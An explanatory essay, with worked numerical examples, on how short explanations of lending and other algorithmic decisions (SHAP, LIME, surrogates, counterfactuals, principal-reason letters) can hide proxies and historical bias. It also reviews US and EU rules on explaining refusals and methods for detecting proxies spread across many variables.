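# Can short explanations of model decisions hide the sources of bias?

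## What would it mean for an explanation to hide a source of bias?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra treatment or bail. Many of these models combine more inputs than anyone can follow, so the organisations that run them often supply a sparse explanation, which is an account of a decision or model that names only a few factors, rules or internal features (patterns of activity inside a neural network that researchers interpret as representing a concept). *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) observes that much of the interest in such explanations comes from worries about discrimination. People hope that an explanation will reveal unfair treatment.

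An applicant for a personal loan in the United States might score 528 points on a bank's model, below the pass mark of 550, and be turned down. The bank's letter lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit report (how often lenders have lately looked up her record). The scores are invented, but the reasons come from a sample letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of model forms from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending. All four reasons may be true, but she cannot learn from the letter alone whether other inputs also lowered her score, whether occupation counts against women more often than men, or why her credit record is short.

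### The terms, applied to one refusal

A variable is an input to the model, such as her income, occupation or postcode. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, on which the law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Even if the bank leaves gender out of the model, the model may still respond to gender through a proxy, which is a variable or combination of variables that carries information about a protected attribute and influences the decision.

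Both halves of that definition matter. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates a variable's capacity to recreate the protected attribute from the model's use of that variable. Postcode may track race closely in a segregated city, but a model that ignores postcode is not using it as a proxy. Many variables can recreate the protected attribute to a small degree, so an auditor who looked only at capacity could flag a great many inputs. In the applicant's case, occupation is the obvious candidate, since men and women tend to hold different jobs. Several inputs that each seem harmless can also form a proxy together.

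The disparity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions or, where stated, in average score. If the bank approves 70 of every 100 men and 55 of every 100 women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap alone does not show whether the cause is a proxy, a real difference in ability to repay, or both. It also does not settle whether the bank is legally liable. The regulator now holds that the US credit-discrimination statute creates no liability for unequal effects alone, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's client update *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

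Historical bias is unfairness in past decisions or conditions that the training data record and the model learns. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) gives a lending example. If a prejudiced bank owner refused loans to minorities, the bank's files contain too little evidence that minorities repay. Calling something historical bias involves a judgement about what the world ought to look like. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this judgement in its definition, under which a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic although in principle it should not. Someone who thinks the existing differences between groups justify unequal treatment will find no historical bias in the same files.

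Label bias is error that arises when the quantity a model is trained to predict misrepresents the quantity of interest differently for different groups. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses models that predict arrest as a substitute for criminal behaviour, although arrests also depend on where police patrol. A lender could make a similar mistake by training a model on which accounts staff passed to debt collectors, if staff pass on some customers' late accounts sooner than others'. Better measurement would remove label bias but not historical bias, which *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out can arise even from perfectly measured data.

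### How the main kinds of explanation work, and where they become short

Most explanations of complex models are post-hoc: someone makes them after training, for a model that is not itself readable. A common form is the attribution, a number saying how much one variable contributed to a decision or to a model's decisions overall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which computes attributions by fitting a small linear model around a single case. To explain the refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs each through the bank's model, and gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then selects K variables and, using only those, finds the linear formula g that minimises

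Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for copy z and π(z) is the weight for closeness. The limit K makes the explanation sparse. With K set to four, the fifth variable gets no weight at all, however near it came to selection. The formula also describes the model only in the neighbourhood of this application, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that variables which matter there may not matter overall, and vice versa.

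SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, brings in the applicant's variables one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For variable i among n variables this gives

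φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the variables in S are known. Suppose the average score is 640. The applicant's short credit record alone lowers the expected score by 20 points, her recent inquiries alone by 10, and both together by 50, because the model penalises the combination. The record accounts for 20 of those 50 points if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so its average is 30. The inquiries account for 10 if they enter first and 30 if they enter second, so their average is 20. Suppose also that, whatever the order, bank references lower the score by 18 points, occupation by 12, and sixteen other variables by 2 each. The reductions total 112 points, which is the difference between the average of 640 and her score of 528.

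So SHAP itself omits nothing. It becomes sparse when somebody prints only the four largest values. One method in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points from independent variables, this method gives the same list as the largest SHAP values.

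A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. It is often a decision tree or a rule list, which is a chain of if-then statements read from the top. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimate what typical inputs look like, generate new ones, run them through the complex model, and use its outputs to choose the question at each branch of a tree. They make the tree sparse by stopping its growth at a readable size. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the complex model.

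*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that agreement on predictions does not guarantee agreement on how to reach them. Bastani and colleagues are therefore too generous in reasoning that a tree which approximates a model well also mirrors its computation. Rudin (2018) gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both variables correlate with race, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly accurately with a rule about race, even though the model never received race as an input.

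Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the case that would have altered the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been approved with £45,000. An algorithm searches for the smallest such change. Wachter and colleagues measure its size by dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread and adding up the results. This measure tends to concentrate the change in a few variables, so the search itself favors sparse explanations. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. For example, an applicant might have been approved with a longer credit record, or with the same record and a different job.

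An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that people can read the model itself, such as a table that awards points for six variables. The table leaves out nothing about how the bank reached its score. Here the shortening happens before or during training, when the developer limits how many variables the model may use. Rudin favours such models for high-stakes decisions and treats sparsity as a useful measure of readability for tabular data, since people can hold only about seven things in mind. Lundberg and Lee, whose own method explains complex models, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

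### What the model used, why outcomes differ, and where the difference came from

Even a complete account of how a model produced a score would leave much of a discrimination complaint unanswered. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. A person who suspects discrimination generally wants to understand both. It helps to distinguish what the model used, why using it produces unequal outcomes, and how the inequality got into the data.

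Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals all address what the model used, with the limits just described. "Type of occupation" is an answer of this kind.

Using occupation leads to unequal outcomes because of how the groups differ. Suppose men receive 30 points for occupation on average and women 22. Since these points are added to the score, occupation contributes 8 points to the gap in average score. This applicant lost more points for bank references than for occupation, 18 against 12, but if men and women have equally good references on average, references contribute nothing to the gap. The order of reasons in one person's letter can thus differ from the order of the causes of the disparity. Tschantz makes the related point that a model may use a proxy and produce unequal outcomes without the proxy causing them, because the inequality may come from another part of the model.

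Explaining how the inequality got into the data requires knowing the history behind it and how the records were kept. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. The other has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The detector had too few examples of women, while the hiring model had learned from human ratings used in place of actual qualification, so adding more of those ratings repeated the error. The engineers could not have worked out which problem they had from a list of the variables in either model.

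### Four ways of hiding

An explanation hides a source of bias when that source affects decisions and a reader who takes the explanation at face value has no reason to suspect it. The simplest way to do this is to leave a factor out. The four reasons in the applicant's letter lowered her score by 80 points, which alone would have left her at 560, above the pass mark. The sixteen unlisted variables took off another 2 points each and put her below it. If several of them carry information about gender, the letter gives no sign of it. Counterfactuals can also leave out a source of bias. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues add that a method that looks for the easiest change will tend to pass over factors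 nobody can change, and may persuade people that they controlled the outcome.

An explanation can also hide bias by citing a proxy for a protected attribute. The letter cites occupation, which the model did use, but occupation may carry weight partly because it holds information about gender. A reader sees only an ordinary business reason. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe how influence that a causal analysis would assign to the protected attribute can be attributed to postcode, occupation and credit history instead. An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a protected attribute. In Rudin's rearrest example, the surrogate cites race, but the model uses age and criminal history.

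Fitting the majority better than the minority is mainly a problem for surrogates and for local approximations such as LIME. Fidelity is an average over cases, so a high overall figure can hide a poor fit for a small group. For example, a surrogate might match a bank's model on 855 of 900 applicants from one group but only 60 of 100 from another. Its overall fidelity would be 91.5 per cent, but it would give the wrong account of two in five decisions about the smaller group. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the problem to a simple approximation having less to go on when a group has few cases. Auditors can address this by computing fidelity for each group separately, as *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) does.

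Finally, an explanation can name a variable but omit its history. "Insufficient credit experience" may be correct, be the largest factor, and apply equally well to every group. But if lenders spent years refusing people from the applicant's neighbourhood, her short record is partly a result of those refusals, and the letter presents it as a fact about her. A more faithful explanation of the model would still omit the history of refusals, because that history was never in the model.

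An explanation can hide bias without any intent to deceive. Intent can make the problem worse, since whoever shortens an explanation chooses what to leave out, and Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders may choose in their own interest. Researchers call it fairwashing when someone deliberately uses an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this risk is inherent in every post-hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, because a fair and an unfair model can yield identical explanations. Their proof sketch relies on a model designed to behave well on the cases an auditor tries, so it shows that such methods cannot rule out that a model is unfair, but not how often an honestly made explanation misleads.

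## Why are explanations kept short, and what speaks for brevity?

The bank could have given the refused applicant a list of all twenty variables that lowered her score, but she would have had little idea what to do with it. Sixteen of them lowered her score by only 2 points each, so correcting a mistake in one would have raised it from 528 to 530, still far below the pass mark of 550. Correcting a mistake about her credit record would have mattered much more. The model deducted more points for a short record combined with frequent inquiries than for the two separately, so with an average record she would have lost 72 points instead of 112 and passed with 568. A list of four reasons directs her to the entries worth checking.

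Lenders have their own reasons to prefer short lists. Barocas and colleagues note that naming a few variables lets a firm keep a model of any complexity, protects its trade secrets and makes the model harder to game. These advantages mainly serve the lender, but applicants also benefit, because a short list may be the most that many of them can get. Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any explanation that reveals the whole model.

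### What experiments show about length

Longer explanations are harder to use. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...*, found that people answered questions less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when they used larger models. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested people on rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the model's output, check a proposed output, or say whether a change to the case would change the output. More complex rules slowed people down in all three tasks. Having to learn new concepts slowed them most, which suggests that the difficulty of an explanation depends on more than its number of lines.

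Predicting a model's output is a different skill from catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested both in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two variables or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those shown the two-variable formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model badly misjudged an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who could not. The researchers suspected information overload. The result favours brevity in one respect, since people made better corrections when they had less to look at. It also gives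 reason to doubt that everyone who understands a short formula will notice where it goes wrong.

A smaller experiment found advantages in fuller explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in how much of the system they covered and how accurately they described it. People understood the system better when the explanations covered more of it. Very oversimplified explanations took more mental effort, and people trusted them less. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the results give reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always easier. None of these tasks involved discrimination, though other experiments have asked people to detect it directly.

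### A short account is easier to dispute

The best argument for brevity may be that short explanations are easier to dispute. A bank that gives four reasons for a refusal makes four claims that the applicant can check against her own papers. If the bank says she has too few bank references and she has three, she knows what to write back. A list of two hundred weighted variables commits the bank to much less in practice. She cannot tell which entries decided the matter or realistically check them all, and the bank can admit an error in one while standing by the refusal.

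Short reasons may also deter discrimination before any letter goes out. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a guidance document on complex algorithms, quotes an appeals court's view that creditors who must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This effect does not require applicants to detect anything, but it does require lenders to expect that a discriminatory reason would look bad in print. It is therefore weaker when a lender's model relies on an innocent-looking proxy.

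The argument for brevity also holds only if a short, true explanation exists. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that this is not guaranteed. Necessary reasons (roughly, facts without which the decision would have been different) are concise, but some decisions have none. Sufficient reasons (roughly, facts that are enough to produce an outcome) always exist, but there can be very many, especially when each variable can take many values. Someone then has to choose a few to show the applicant, who does not see the rest.

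### The asthma rule

A well-known success for short explanations comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted variables, scored 0.77. Another method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma.

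Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients, because the networks had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

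People could spot the fault because the rule was short enough to read and contradicted what they already knew. The rule did not include intensive care, so they had to infer that cause from their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Bias in lending will often be harder to spot this way. A rule that applicants with short credit records are riskier is consistent with what loan officers believe, so it gives them no reason to ask why some people's records are short.

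### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires lenders to send a refusal letter called an adverse action notice. Regulation B sets out the details. The lender must give the specific "principal reasons" for the refusal and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but according to an official comment, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Barocas and colleagues report that lenders treat four as a limit in practice.

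Credit scores come under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing an applicant must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them. The lender must also give its principal reasons for the refusal, which may be different. For example, a missed payment might have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan mainly because of her occupation.

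The lender doesn't have to explain each reason in detail. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post the CFPB has since archived, agency staff presented this as useful flexibility for lenders whose models depend on unintuitive relationships. They also acknowledged that the official methods for choosing principal reasons date from 1982 and that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to modern models.

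The agency took a stricter position in its later Circular 2022-03. A lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give accurate and specific reasons for its decisions, and not understanding the model is no defence. According to a footnote, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the models that are hardest to interpret.

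A second circular, 2023-03, addressed vague reasons. The CFPB (2024) gave the example of a model that refuses someone because of her chosen profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. The same goes for a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops and then cites only "purchasing history". This demand for detail matters for proxies because an applicant who is told her projected income is insufficient will think about her salary, while one who is told that her profession counted against her may wonder who else works in it.

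The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* records. They were among 67 guidance documents covered by its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), in which the agency did not dispute the content of any of them and left open the possibility of reinstating some. The circulars interpreted existing law and imposed no requirements of their own, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in the statute and in Regulation B.

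It is unclear whether the CFPB has issued a newer circular. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, tells mortgage lenders that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, making lenders fully responsible for explaining the decisions of complex algorithms. The CFPB newsroom page did not list this circular in early December 2026, but that is weak evidence because the page also omitted a major rule from April. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, which also dates from May and has a number that differs by one digit. A mix-up seems more likely than a new circular, particularly because the agency had recently withdrawn its old one.

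### The change to disparate impact

The rule from April matters more for group-level bias. Regulation B long recognised disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed one group, unless the practice served a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The CFPB proposed removing this principle in November 2025 and issued a final rule on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, reproduces the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Neutral criteria now break the rule only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis.

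The agency had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The courts may still overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged it in federal court in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC points out that people can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under the laws of some states.

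The new rule left adverse action notices alone, so the federal credit regulator has kept the requirement to explain individual refusals while dropping the rule for examining unequal effects across groups. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter citing employment history might give an applicant something to investigate, but she could not learn from it whether anyone intended an unequal effect.

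### Explanation rights in the European Union

In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice treated excessive length as a defect in an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

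Under the ruling, if the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The customer can thus receive a short account while an official examines a fuller one.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would begin to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not name Article 86, but the delay would leave the right with little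 practical effect in the meantime, because it applies only when a system counts as high-risk. Like the US rules, Article 86 concerns decisions about individuals, and "main elements" lets organisations select what to include much as "principal reasons" does.

### The choices behind four reasons

The official US comment offers two methods for selecting reasons, which can give different results. One compares the applicant with all applicants, as in the letter discussed earlier, and the other compares her with people who only just passed. The invented scorecard below adds up points, and its last two columns show how far she falls short of each group's average.

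| Variable | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit record | 20 | 50 | 24 | 30 | 4 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Bank references | 10 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| Occupation | 18 | 30 | 29 | 12 | 11 |
| Rent payment history | 22 | 30 | 31 | 8 | 9 |
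| Years at current address | 25 | 31 | 32 | 6 | 7 |

Her letter would cite her credit record, inquiries, references and occupation under the first method, and her references, occupation, rent history and years at her address under the second. Her short credit record, the largest shortfall on the first list, is missing from the second because people who only just pass tend to have short records too. If rent history or address is a proxy for race, only the second letter would mention it. Both letters would be accurate and follow official advice. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

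A counterfactual explanation requires a different choice, that of a common scale for unlike things. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders, one whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant would pass with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. On the first lender's scale, the extra income counts as 1.6 years, so the extra year is the smaller change and the letter mentions her time in the job. On the second lender's scale, the income counts as 0.8 years, so the letter mentions her income. If women tend to have been in their jobs for less time because they take more career breaks, only the first letter mentions a factor that may explain a gap between men and women.

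Principal reasons are meant to justify a decision by showing what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to show how to get a different decision next time. Counterfactuals tend to leave out factors that nobody can change, so someone who suspects discrimination generally needs principal reasons, although a counterfactual may look more helpful.

Advice can also fail because of what it leaves out. An applicant advised to raise her income may move to a better-paid job, unaware that the model also rewards time with one employer, and be refused again. An explanation that lists only "length of employment" may not even tell her whether a longer or shorter time would help. Barocas and colleagues describe a possible model that favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed five or more. Loans can also be approved at different interest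 rates, so a lender that explains how to qualify has to pick a rate to explain, and could pick the one that earns it the most.

To choose better reasons, the lender would need to know more about each applicant's life, such as her health or family plans, and Barocas and colleagues object that gathering this information would invade her privacy. Offering many alternative explanations would avoid some of the guesswork, but it would gradually reveal the model, which is what the lender wanted to prevent by keeping explanations short. These objections don't show that four reasons are worse than twenty, but the applicant doesn't see how the lender chose the four, and the regulator usually doesn't either.

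### Can one person's reasons reveal a gap between groups?

A single refusal letter describes one person, so it cannot show a gap in approval rates between groups. Collecting every letter would not be enough either. Suppose a bank refuses 300 men and 450 women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, the bank approved 70 per cent of the men and 55 per cent of the women, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 1,000 men and 1,500 women applied, it approved 70 per cent of each group, and there is no gap. The letters would be identical in both cases, because they go only to people the bank refused and don't show how many it approved.

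An investigator would need the number of applicants in each group, but Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages. So investigators often have to estimate these characteristics from names and addresses, which adds error.

Individual reasons can still start an inquiry. A letter that cites a protected attribute is evidence by itself. A letter that cites an unexpected factor shows an investigator where to look. In a 2008 complaint, for example, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut people's credit limits for shopping at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. Two applicants with similar finances can also compare their letters and find that the bank treated them differently. The invented bank cites occupation in 40 per cent of its letters to women and 30 per cent of its letters to men. That difference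 cannot show that approval rates differ, but it gives an investigator good reason to ask the bank for its application records and to look at occupation first.

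## Can a list of top factors miss a proxy spread over many variables?

An investigator who looks at occupation first assumes that one variable, or a handful, produces most of the gap. That is true of some models, but in a model with dozens of inputs, many small differences can also add up to a large gap, and none of them would appear in a list of top factors.

### How a list gets cut

The simplest way to make a list of top factors is to compute an attribution for every variable, rank the variables by the size of their attributions, and print the top k. The ranking uses one applicant's attributions if the list describes a single decision, but a list for the whole model commonly uses the average size of each variable's attribution over many applicants, ignoring whether the variable raised or lowered the score.

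Another method makes the cut during fitting. To describe a model f with a linear formula, an analyst chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the formula reproduces the model's output on n cases. The second part, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless the variable improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so a larger λ gives a shorter list. When the variables vary independently and all have a standard deviation of 1, every coefficient shrinks toward zero by λ, and any that was smaller than λ becomes zero. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, associate this penalty with LIME. They associate fitting without a penalty with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates attributions from altered copies of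 a case, and they shorten its results by keeping only the k largest.

Both methods favour variables that change the score a lot from one applicant to the next, without accounting for how a variable's values differ between groups.

### Twenty small differences

Suppose a bank's score is 0.6 times income plus 0.1 times each of 20 other variables, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. There are two groups of equal size, A and B. Within each group, all 21 variables have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of one another. On average, group A is ahead by 0.2 standard deviations in income and by 0.4 in each of the others. The gap in average score is

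0.6 × 0.2 + 20 × (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.12 + 0.80 = 0.92

Income comes first in any ordinary ranking because its typical attribution is about six times that of any other variable. It accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in scores within each group, but only 13 per cent of the gap between the groups. A global top-four list includes income and three of the other variables. Income contributes 0.12 to the gap and the other three together contribute another 0.12, for a total of 0.24, or 26 per cent of the gap. No other choice of four variables would account for more.

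The L1 penalty does no better. It keeps only income when λ is between about 0.18 and 0.65, and all 21 variables when λ is below about 0.18. This threshold is higher than 0.1, the weight of each small variable, because the differences between the groups make the variables slightly correlated across all applicants. In a real sample, chance differences would break the tie among the twenty small variables, and the penalty would keep three of them.

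If the variables follow bell curves and the bank approves everyone above the midpoint between the two group averages, it approves 73 per cent of group A and 27 per cent of group B. Someone who knew the group averages for the four listed variables and assumed the groups were equal on the rest would predict a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 46.

Comparing refusal letters would not reveal the pattern either. Suppose every letter cites four reasons. Because the twenty small variables are interchangeable, each appears equally often, in 15 per cent of letters if the bank always cites income and in 20 per cent if it never does. The share of letters citing any one of them can therefore differ between the groups by at most 5 points, however large the gap in approvals. Occupation stood out earlier because of a 10-point difference.

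### How weak signals add up

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a variable separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen member of group A has a higher value than a randomly chosen member of group B. An AUC of 0.5 means the variable separates the groups no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

For one of the small variables, the average difference between two such people is 0.4, and the standard deviation of that difference is √2, or about 1.41, which gives an AUC of about 0.61. When the twenty variables are added together, the group averages are 20 × 0.4 = 8 apart, but the standard deviation within each group grows only to √20, or about 4.5, because one person's high and low values partly cancel. The AUC of the sum is about 0.90. The three small variables on the list together have an AUC of only 0.69.

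Each variable looks nearly harmless, but their sum identifies the group fairly reliably. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as a real example of inputs that together can reveal gender.

### A search for combined proxies

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, devised a way to look for such combinations directly. Their method applies to models that add up weighted variables. It considers every "component" of the score, meaning any sum that keeps some fraction of each variable's term:

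P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

A component of the score counts as a proxy if its association with the protected attribute and its influence on the score both pass set thresholds. Association is the square of the component's correlation with the attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the whole score. A component can include just a fraction of a variable, because the strongest proxy may need all of one variable and only part of another. In an illustration by Yeom and colleagues, one variable is too weakly associated with the attribute to count as a proxy and another has too little influence, but 70 per cent of the first plus all of the second passes both thresholds.

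Applied to the invented score, the two measures give these results:

| Part of the score | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| One small variable | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| All 20 small variables together | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. At that level, none of the twenty variables counts as a proxy on its own, but together they clearly do.

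There are infinitely many components, so the search uses geometry. It represents each variable as an arrow whose length shows how much the variable varies. The smaller the angle between that arrow and the arrow for the protected attribute, the stronger the association. All components with enough association lie inside a cone around the protected attribute's arrow, or inside the mirror-image cone for negative correlations, and the search looks for the longest one. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version, which ran in under a second on their data. The approximation overstates influence and can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model contains no proxy above the thresholds.

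Yeom and colleagues tried the search on a model they had built to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, using the 90 variables left after they removed those that measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white percentages of the population. One proxy combined 58 of the 90 variables and had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single variable had an association of 0.73. They also tested exempting one variable that a user might have a good reason to rely on. This made little difference, because the remaining variables still formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

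The model was deliberately naive, and it described places instead of people. A variable with an association of 0.73 is also hardly hidden, and readers who saw it on a short list would have asked about race at once. But dropping that variable would have looked like an easy remedy, and it probably would not have worked.

### Checking variables one at a time

Like a short list of top factors, many lenders' own checks can miss a proxy spread over many variables because they test variables one at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial firms test for discrimination. Interviewees described reviewing each variable for a close correlation with a protected attribute, and some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. When a model produces an unjustified gap, most firms rely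 on "drop-one" analysis, removing one variable, retraining the model and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

In the invented example, if the other weights stay the same, removing a small variable cuts the gap from 0.92 to 0.88, and removing income cuts it to 0.80. Drop-one analysis would single out income, the variable on which the groups differ least. Interviewees broadly agreed that such methods no longer work for complex models, but many of their firms kept using them because they feared that newer methods, which use data about race or sex, would themselves count as discrimination.

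A more sensitive test of single variables would not solve the problem. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes dividing a variable's values into regions, such as tenths, and finding the region where one group is most concentrated. The test flags the variable if the group's share of that region reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence required. This catches some proxies that the AUC misses. In one simulation, a group made up 20 per cent of the population but about 91 per cent of the people in one range of a variable, and the AUC was still only 0.52.

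For two groups of equal size, even a lenient B of 3 sets the threshold at 75 per cent. In the invented example, group A makes up 67 per cent of the top tenth on any one small variable, so the test flags none of the twenty. Group A makes up 98 per cent of the top tenth on their sum, which would exceed even the 95 per cent threshold for a strict B of 19. Sharma acknowledges that several variables can jointly reveal the group even when each stays below the threshold. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which has patents pending on the method.

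*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls such a combination a complex proxy and says it is also harder to show that a model uses one. A tester can check a single variable by changing its value and watching the output, but to check a combination, the tester has to know which variables to change together. Raising one of the twenty by the full difference between the groups moves the score by just 0.04.

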